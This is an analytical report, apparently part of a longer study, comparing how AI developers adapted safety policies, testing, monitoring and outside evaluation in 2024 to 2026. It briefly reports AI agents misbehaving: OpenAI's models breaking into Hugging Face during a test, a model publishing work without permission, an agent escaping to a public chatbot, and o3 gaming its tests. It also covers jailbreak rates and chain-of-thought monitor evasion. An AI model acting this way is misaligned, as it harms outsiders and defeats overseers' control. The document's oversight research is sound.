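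DeepSeek's main test used 1,120 questions in Chinese and English about discrimination, crime, harm to people and ethics. DeepSeek then combined the questions with jailbreaks from a collection of 2,232 templates. It tested its models with and without the filter it uses in its own service. The filter checks each user's message against a list of keywords, sends suspicious conversations to another model for review, and withdraws answers that break the rules.

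| Model | Unsafe answers to direct questions | Unsafe answers with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, without the filter | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| R1, without the filter | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| R1, with the filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

The filter made a large difference, mostly by refusing requests. With jailbreaks, R1 and its filter rejected 87.3% of requests. But anyone who downloads R1's weights gets the model without the filter, so for those users the relevant figure is 85.9%. DeepSeek recommended that developers who build services on R1 add a similar filter, which was useful advice, but it came after the model's January release.

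V3 and R1 started from the same base model, so comparing them suggests that R1's reasoning training made it easier to jailbreak, though other differences in post-training could explain some of the gap. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, an academic study from April 2025, also found some evidence that R1 was substantially less safe than V3. It showed that R1 could write jailbreaks that worked on itself and on other companies' models.

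*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), published in *Nature*, describes R1's own level of safety as moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's. That is fair for direct questions but not for jailbreaks, where R1 gave unsafe answers almost three times as often as GPT-4o. The comparison somewhat disadvantages R1, because GPT-4o's results include the effect of any filters OpenAI applies, but it is still the right one for someone choosing between OpenAI's service and a downloaded copy of R1.

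The evaluation covers little besides harmful content. DeepSeek reported no trial of whether R1 helps novices make biological weapons, and no tests for deception or sabotage. The lack of agent tests matters less because R1 could not use tools. DeepSeek's report, which came after a 240-day delay, is detailed, but it resembles a good chatbot evaluation from 2024 more than OpenAI's system card for o1.

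### Scores for the policies themselves

Dates give no indication of whether a policy is any good. Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, tried to measure that by scoring twelve companies' policies against standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power:

1. They took 65 criteria from an earlier SaferAI proposal and grouped them under four headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Each heading counts equally towards the total.
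2. They gave each policy between 0% and 100% on every criterion. A firm promise earns more than a statement that a company "may" do something.
3. One researcher scored the first three headings and another scored governance. Two more checked that the scores were consistent across companies.

The totals range from 8% for Cohere, a Canadian developer, to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing provision for each criterion would score 54%, so much of the shortfall is in measures that at least one competitor had already promised to take.

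The policies did comparatively well on procedures for deciding whether to develop or release a model, where most scored at least 50%. All twelve scored zero for commitments not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Nine scored zero for looking for risks nobody has thought of yet, and the other three scored no more than 10%. The median was also zero for having a senior executive responsible for risk, and 6% for measures against losing control of a model. Loss of control is particularly relevant to agents, and the low median suggests that many companies had added this risk to their policies without working out what to do about it.

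These scores measure written promises. As Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, a company with careful staff and a vague policy can score below one that writes good promises and ignores them, and outsiders can't tell the two apart without independent audits. The criteria also give more weight to detail than to fitness for new kinds of model, so a precise but outdated rule can score higher than a vaguer one that suits current models better. Anthropic, for example, earned 100% for specifying how often it would test because version 2.2 of its policy gave both a compute multiple and a time limit, even though the multiple was a poor fit for reasoning models.

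The scores are also becoming outdated, as they cover Anthropic's policy from before the company removed its promise to pause. SaferAI also helped write the policy of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. The study discloses this conflict of interest.

### Grades for the companies

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than policies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published the latest edition in July. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. They also surveyed the companies, and five responded. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades.

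| Developer | Policy score from Stelling and colleagues | Index: overall grade | Index: safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | C- |
| xAI | 16% | F | D |
| DeepSeek | No policy to score | F | F |

Anthropic and OpenAI score highest on both measures, but the measures differ on Meta and Google. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta slightly higher than Google because Meta's policy describes threats and monitoring in more detail. The index also covers published research, testing and the behaviour of released models, and Google did much better than Meta on these.

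Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between the Winter 2025 edition and this one. The reviewers credited it with more internal and external testing, though it had left out tests for manipulation. xAI fell from fourth to seventh. For the first time since the index began, it didn't return the survey, and the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. DeepSeek still hadn't published a framework, though it released its V4 model after the institute had chosen which companies to grade. No company got more than a D+ for its preparations against existential risk.

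A company's grade can change for reasons unrelated to its conduct. The reviewers decide how much weight to give each indicator, and this edition added a reviewer and two indicators. The index also counts whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement the institute organised, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence. A company could reasonably oppose that statement and still test its models well.

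The reviewers also depend mostly on what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify the companies' claims and struggles to distinguish poor transparency from poor safety work. According to Cumming's *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (2025), an earlier edition concluded that companies often did less than they had promised. The latest edition's evidence ends on 3 June 2026, a month before OpenAI discovered the break-in at Hugging Face, so the grades reflect neither that failure nor the controls OpenAI introduced afterwards.

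Testing the models directly avoids some of these problems. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) introduced an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public tests with a new one that uses common jailbreak techniques. A developer can't improve its score by writing a better policy. But refusals were already the best-documented part of chatbot safety in 2024. A model that refuses every dangerous request may still delete the wrong files or break out of its sandbox.

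### Early on one part, late on another

A separate count for agents shows how much the delay can vary within one company. OpenAI released Operator, its browser agent, on 23 January 2025:

| OpenAI's change | Date | Days after Operator |
|---|---|---|
| System card covering mistakes and prompt injection | 23 January 2025 | 0 |
| Scaling policy revised with agents in mind | 15 April 2025 | 82 |
| Monitoring required for all training and tests that use tools, for its most capable models | 18 August 2026 | 572 |

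These delays average 218 days, but none of them is close to that figure. OpenAI protected customers from its agent immediately but was very slow to protect outsiders from agents in training, which is where the most serious incident occurred. A single ranking of developers by speed would hide this difference.

Anthropic and Google also adapted unevenly. Anthropic published a safety document on 22 October 2024, the day it released computer use, but its first broad alignment assessment came seven months later, with Claude Opus 4. Google expanded its safety policy to cover deceptive models in February 2025, but released Gemini 2.5 Pro the next month without a model card.

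A developer may publish a system card on the day of release and still have finished testing late, after its staff and computer systems had been exposed to the model for weeks. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing had finished only after a period of broad use by its own staff.

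## Why some developers adapted sooner than others

How soon a developer adapted may have depended on the capability of its models, its safety staff, outside evaluators, past failures, competition, the law, and whether it publishes its models' weights. Sorting companies into careful and careless ones can't explain the differences, because OpenAI was early with its system cards but late in monitoring agents during training.

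The evidence for all of these explanations comes from comparing cases. Such comparisons cannot measure how much each factor matters, because only about a dozen developers have published a scaling policy and the possible causes overlap. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, both build leading models, employ established safety teams and have worked with outside testers for years. If they adapt faster than xAI, nobody can tell how much each of these contributed. A single case can still show that an explanation is incomplete.

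### Meeting the problem first

Staff can't study a failure that their models are still too weak to produce. The company with the most capable model therefore tends to run into new problems first, and has the most immediate reason to change its rules.

The biology safeguards of 2025 are the best evidence that the timing of safety changes followed models' abilities much more closely than developers' policies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had different policies and tests, but within about ten weeks each added protections to a model whose biological risks it could no longer rule out. Similarly, OpenAI had the first reasoning model and was the first to search a model's reasoning for deception.

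Changes to scaling policies are harder to explain by how early a developer encountered the problem. Google released its first reasoning model later than OpenAI but revised its policy sooner. xAI fits this explanation even less well, because it encountered the problem with Grok 4 and then removed the thresholds that the model had exceeded.

DeepSeek is a rough test of how much exposure explains about when developers adapted. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, DeepSeek put its V4 model three to six months behind the leading models. If exposure alone determined the timing, DeepSeek's safety work should trail by about as much. But R1's safety report came eight months after R1, and the company still had no scaling policy in June 2026. R1 may have been closer to the leading models than V4, or further behind, but this wouldn't explain the eight-month delay,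 which is counted from R1's own release.

Exposure is therefore a good explanation of who discovers a problem and a poor one of what they do about it.

### Safety staff and the power to delay

A good test can take months to build. A company with a standing safety team can have one ready when a new model arrives, instead of starting from scratch under pressure to release. But a team that can only give advice may find a danger and still fail to stop the release.

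Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, and Stelling and colleagues gave it 75% for having an executive in charge of risk. The next highest scores were 25%, for G42, Cohere and Microsoft. Anthropic published a safety report on the day it released its first reasoning model. xAI, where reviewers for the *AI Safety Index* found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, took 184 days to publish its first such report.

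OpenAI isn't among the four companies with a documented risk executive, yet it adapted as quickly as Anthropic. Under its Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI had also recently lost senior safety staff. Windows Central reports that Jan Leike, its head of alignment, left in 2024 after disagreeing with the leadership over safety strategy, a few months before the o1-preview system card came out. The departures may have done more harm to less visible work, such as controlling agents in training, but outsiders can't check.

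Google is another awkward case. It employs experienced safety researchers, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still came out before its model card.

Stelling and colleagues' scores suggest that most companies could have given safety staff more power. The median company scores 20% on governance, while a company that copied the best existing provision on every point would score 75%. This is the largest such gap in their study. Seven of the twelve policies score zero for involving internal auditors, and it is often unclear who makes the final decision or can veto it. Banks and airlines have had auditors and risk officers for decades, so fixing these gaps doesn't depend on solving a scientific problem.

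A safety team is probably close to necessary for adapting quickly, though a company that cares about safety is also more likely to hire one. The effect of giving that team authority to delay releases is much harder to judge, because outsiders can see that a release went ahead but rarely learn whether someone asked for a delay and was overruled.

### Outside evaluators

Outside testers can bring methods that a developer hasn't built, and they have less reason to accept a convenient result. A developer that gives them an early version of a model can still act on what they find.

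OpenAI has supported outside tests of early model versions since GPT-4. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that o3's testers included the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo and the security company Pattern Labs, and that they received both early versions and final release candidates. Outside tests of GPT-5 covered long-running autonomy, scheming, resistance to oversight, laboratory planning and hacking.

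Outsiders seem to have influenced developers in a few cases. Apollo advised against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic later changed the model's training. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, judged the argument inadequately supported, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version accordingly. DeepSeek's case may be the most informative, because the company had shown little interest in publishing safety tests until reviewers for *Nature*, where it wanted to publish, asked about them.

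However, outside evaluators with access to a company's models may still miss its weak points. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, to assess the risk from misaligned agents inside the companies. Less than four months after the pilot ended, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a kind of test that OpenAI's monitoring had not fully covered.

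The comparison between companies is also biased, because those that invite scrutiny would probably have adapted quickly without it. Outside evaluation looks moderately useful for finding faults in particular models and documents, but there is little evidence that it made whole companies adapt faster.

#### Assessors inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the purpose is to help evaluators understand a company's systems as well as the company does. Companies can't publish everything relevant to a safety decision, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so a trusted outsider examines the evidence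 and publishes conclusions.

Сизов (2026) gives the terms for METR's team at Anthropic in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Mowshowitz (2026) goes through OpenAI's four agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* adds details about one of them.

| Arrangement | Task | Main terms |
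|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices | Six researchers with company laptops, office space and internal tools; Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto publication |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Find out whether models work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
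| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Review OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks on site, with findings for the company and the public |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analyse what happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published findings |

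OpenAI's pilot is narrower than what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes it as much more restrictive than employee-level access. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but regards the terms as a retreat from the promise. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that other researchers think the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

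Apollo Research secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this meta-transparency. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and how it affects the conclusions.

METR has already used a similar right at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) covers METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. It then disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In the spring pilot, METR had reported that, apart from stated exceptions, the companies held back nothing important to its conclusions. With closer access, METR may have seen better evidence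 but been able to share less of it with readers.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. However, METR took no payment for the assessment, only free use of Anthropic's models, and it published a finding unfavourable to Anthropic.

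Gyges' point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but a bank can't ask its examiners to leave.

Evaluators' financial dependence on developers may also become a problem. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or report, and no settled way to fund them. It also thinks that evaluators shouldn't depend financially on the company they evaluate, but a partnership of this size will make that independence difficult to guarantee.

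These arrangements seem to be a result of the failures in the summer of 2026, and they are too recent to explain why companies differed in 2024 and 2025.

### Rules that followed a failure

After a failure, staff who have been asking for monitoring can point to a specific case of what happened without it, and managers find it harder to put the work off. If this explains much of the adaptation, new rules should cluster after failures.

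Some do, but only on one side of the safety process:

| Change | Date | Failure that came first |
|---|---|---|
| Search of o1's reasoning for deception | September 2024 | None outside tests |
| Confirmations and an injection monitor in Operator | January 2025 | None outside tests |
| Stronger biology safeguards at three companies | May to August 2025 | None |
| Monitoring of whole sessions at OpenAI | By July 2026 | A model published its work without permission |
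| Monitoring of all tool use by OpenAI's leading models | August 2026 | The break-in at Hugging Face |
| No internet access in OpenAI's frontier training | October 2026 | An agent in training reached a public chatbot |

Developers anticipated harm from customers and attackers, but OpenAI mostly waited until its own agents caused trouble before controlling them properly. One likely reason is that customers, journalists and jailbreakers examine a released product within hours, while few people see what an agent does in a training run unless it reaches somebody outside the company.

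Anthropic seems to have followed a similar path. An October report cited by Сизов describes the company cutting its internal tests off from the live internet. The report was published after Anthropic had disclosed its own models' break-ins.

But developers don't always change their rules after a failure. METR documented dozens of incidents at the major companies in its report on the spring pilot, and OpenAI made its main changes to training only after July. Damage to an outsider seems to have mattered much more than incidents in a report. Companies also seem to learn slowly from ordinary mistakes in test set-ups. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have each had a model attack a real system after a configuration error gave it internet access.

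A recent failure is the best-supported explanation for the changes to internal controls in 2026. The order of events fits, and few other explanations account for why OpenAI acted in August and not in March. But OpenAI also learned in August that Astra might reach its Critical threshold for hacking, so both the failure and greater exposure gave it reason to act.

### Competition and the time allowed for testing

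In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers had six months with GPT-4 but sometimes got less than a week with newer models. A current tester called the shorter testing reckless. Some OpenAI researchers also said the company was no longer testing rigorously for risks such as biological weapons.

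METR had a similar complaint about o3 and o4-mini. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR had less time to test them than earlier models such as o1, and expected that more effort would have shown better performance. METR also noticed that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favour, which a longer study might have clarified.

OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. Its new Preparedness Framework, published within days of the *Financial Times* story, added automated tests, which partly answer the criticism. They can do in hours what once took people weeks, and OpenAI released o1-preview, o1, Operator, deep research, GPT-4.1 and o3 within about seven months, so six months of testing for each would have been impractical. But a trial in which people spend two days writing plans, or an expert's search for new jailbreaks, can't be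 sped up in the same way. A few days also looks short compared with the month or so that Anthropic's policy at the time allowed for a full round of tests.

Competition may not have caused companies to shorten their tests. Reasoning training let them improve a model without a long new pre-training run, so releases might have sped up even at a company with no rivals.

Critics saw clearer evidence of competitive pressure in OpenAI's clause allowing it to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus, who took the clause as a sign that "competitive pressure—not safety" governs the company's decisions. The article also quotes people who praised the framework for its clearer risk categories and its attention to models that evade safeguards. The clause shows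 that OpenAI planned for competition, but OpenAI has not announced using it, so it doesn't show that competition has lowered any safeguard.

Competition can also raise standards. Altman promised embedded evaluators in response to Anthropic's pledge, and OpenAI signed its first agreements two months later. The terms were weaker than he had promised, but OpenAI might not have signed any agreements without Anthropic's example.

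Competition doesn't easily explain the differences between companies, since all of them face it. It could still matter more to a company that is trying to catch up, because that company gains more by skipping a report. xAI and DeepSeek fit that pattern, but both also differ from the leaders in most other relevant ways.

#### Whether one company can afford to wait

Developers often argue that a company that pauses alone only lets a less careful one take the lead. Defenders of Anthropic's 2026 rewrite add that when the evidence of danger is as ambiguous as it is for biological weapons, a lone pause might not convince anyone of the danger, and close competitors would see an opportunity.

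That is a serious argument against a pause of several years, but a much weaker one against a pause of a few weeks. OpenAI's two training pauses in 2026 each lasted two weeks or less, and it still released Astra 16 days after announcing the first pause. This shows that at least one leading developer could manage short pauses, though a company with a smaller lead or less money might find them harder.

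The argument does not apply to most reporting delays. Writing up tests that staff have already run takes days or weeks.

### What the law requires

Two sets of rules now give scaling policies some legal force. Zhu and Stelling and colleagues describe their main requirements:

| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers that sign the code, one way to show compliance with the AI Act | Large developers of frontier models |
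| The policy | Keep a safety and security framework and supply it to the EU's AI Office | Publish a framework, which must cover internal use |
| Reviews and changes | Review it at least once a year; send each update to the AI Office within five business days, with a changelog of how and why it changed | Publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification |
| Penalties in SB 53 | — | Up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework |

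SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. A law like this can speed up adaptation by setting a deadline and requiring companies to cover risks they would otherwise leave out.

The Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI (2026) announced on 28 May is good evidence for the second effect. It covers material contributions to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, far less harm than the Preparedness Framework tracks. It also brings back a form of the persuasion risk category that OpenAI had dropped.

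OpenAI's treatment of loss of control changed the most. In 2025, OpenAI treated a model's ability to undermine safeguards as a research topic with no threshold. Its Frontier Governance Framework has three tiers for loss of control. At the second, a model can reliably evade detection, even by someone monitoring its chain of thought. At the third, monitoring can no longer reliably detect an escape from human control or rule one out. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory, so they don't yet work like the thresholds for hacking. OpenAI also has to write down why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make that reasoning invalid.

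The framework did not prevent the summer's main failure, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. It had been public for little more than a month at the time. It also applies mainly to released models, so it barely covered, if at all, a cybersecurity test of a model that OpenAI never planned to release.

There is also no sign that the duty to justify changes has made companies more open about them. On Zhu's strict measure, developers did not clearly identify 60% of the material changes in three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect, and 67% in five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law had no effect or that it made companies less open. xAI published no account of its June 2026 revision, which made 44 material changes.

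Zhu argues that both sets of rules require the wrong thing. They require a company to justify changes to its policy, but it can write a good justification without listing what changed. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and its direction.

SB 53 may even discourage firm promises. A company that can be fined for breaking its own framework takes less risk by writing that it "may" do something than that it "will". Lawyers may prefer the vaguer wording even though the $1 million fine is small, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company above the law's $500 million threshold, and even though Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

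Another side effect is that a company's promises may now be spread over two documents. Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits into a separate compliance framework but didn't connect the two in its account of the revision. The framework has a changelog covering four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers can't check the changelog against them.

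The law explains well why certain documents exist and what they cover, but it explains little about who adapted first, because most of the differences between developers appeared before it took effect.

### Published weights

Most of the safeguards that developers built in 2025 run on the developer's own computers. They do not come with the model when someone downloads its weights:

| Safeguard | On the developer's service | With downloaded weights |
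|---|---|---|
| Refusals learned in training | Work unless someone jailbreaks the model | More training can remove them |
| Classifiers that scan messages | The developer can apply them to everyone | Work only if the person running the model installs them |
| Account bans and vetted access | Available | There is no account to ban |
| Fixes for new jailbreaks | Reach every user at once | Reach only people who install them |
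| Withdrawing the model | Possible | Copies remain in use |

A developer that publishes weights gets less protection from safeguards such as filters, because it can't add them to copies that people have already downloaded. It may therefore put less effort into them. DeepSeek's R1, for example, was far easier to jailbreak without the company's filter.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats publishing a model's weights as a reason for new tests, and the company's legal framework adjusts safeguards to a model's "release and distribution strategy". But in practice, a developer that plans to publish a dangerous model has few options beyond removing the dangerous knowledge in training or deciding not to publish.

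Publishing a model's weights is a strong explanation for why some safeguards are absent, but a weak one for missing or late reports and slow testing. DeepSeek could have run its safety tests before January 2025 and published the results with the weights. Testing before release is more important for an open model because the developer can't recall the weights. xAI served Grok 4 from its own computers and was still six weeks late with the model card.

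### Two theories of the gap between rules and practice

Zhu uses two theories from the study of organisations to explain why companies describe their own changes so poorly. The theories also help explain, more broadly, why a company can have a good rule on paper but do something different in practice.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of structural secrecy while studying the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. In a large organisation, specialists each see only their own part of the work, so nobody sees how many small departures from the rules have accumulated. The theory predicts gaps wherever responsibility is divided, but gives no reason to expect that those gaps will make the organisation look good.

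John Meyer and Brian Rowan described a different process, usually called decoupling, in which an organisation adopts formal rules partly because outsiders expect them, then keeps its daily work separate from those rules. If this theory applies to AI developers, we would expect their practice to fall short of their public promises, and changes that look bad to be less visible than changes that look good.

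Zhu finds some support for both structural secrecy and decoupling. For 34% of material changes, a company's account mentioned the general area but not the particular change. Structural secrecy predicts this, because the people who write a changelog describe the themes they had in mind and miss individual promises that changed. But in seven of the eight revisions that came with an account, companies were also less clear about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. Of the two explanations, only decoupling predicts this difference. The support for decoupling is limited, however, because the difference nearly disappears on Zhu's lenient measure.

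The incomplete monitoring at OpenAI looks more like structural secrecy, because leaving out cybersecurity tests harmed the company's image considerably and did not help it. The embedded evaluators look more like decoupling, because the chief executive publicly promised employee-level access and the agreements provided less. Neither case is conclusive, since OpenAI may have stopped monitoring where the cost became inconvenient, and it may still extend the pilots.

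The remedy depends on whether the problem is structural secrecy or decoupling. A company can fix much of the first itself by keeping one log of all incidents, marking every edit to its policy, and making one person responsible for checking that every activity is covered by some team. In a case of decoupling, the company has little reason to look closely, so someone outside it has to compare the rule with the practice and be free to publish the result.
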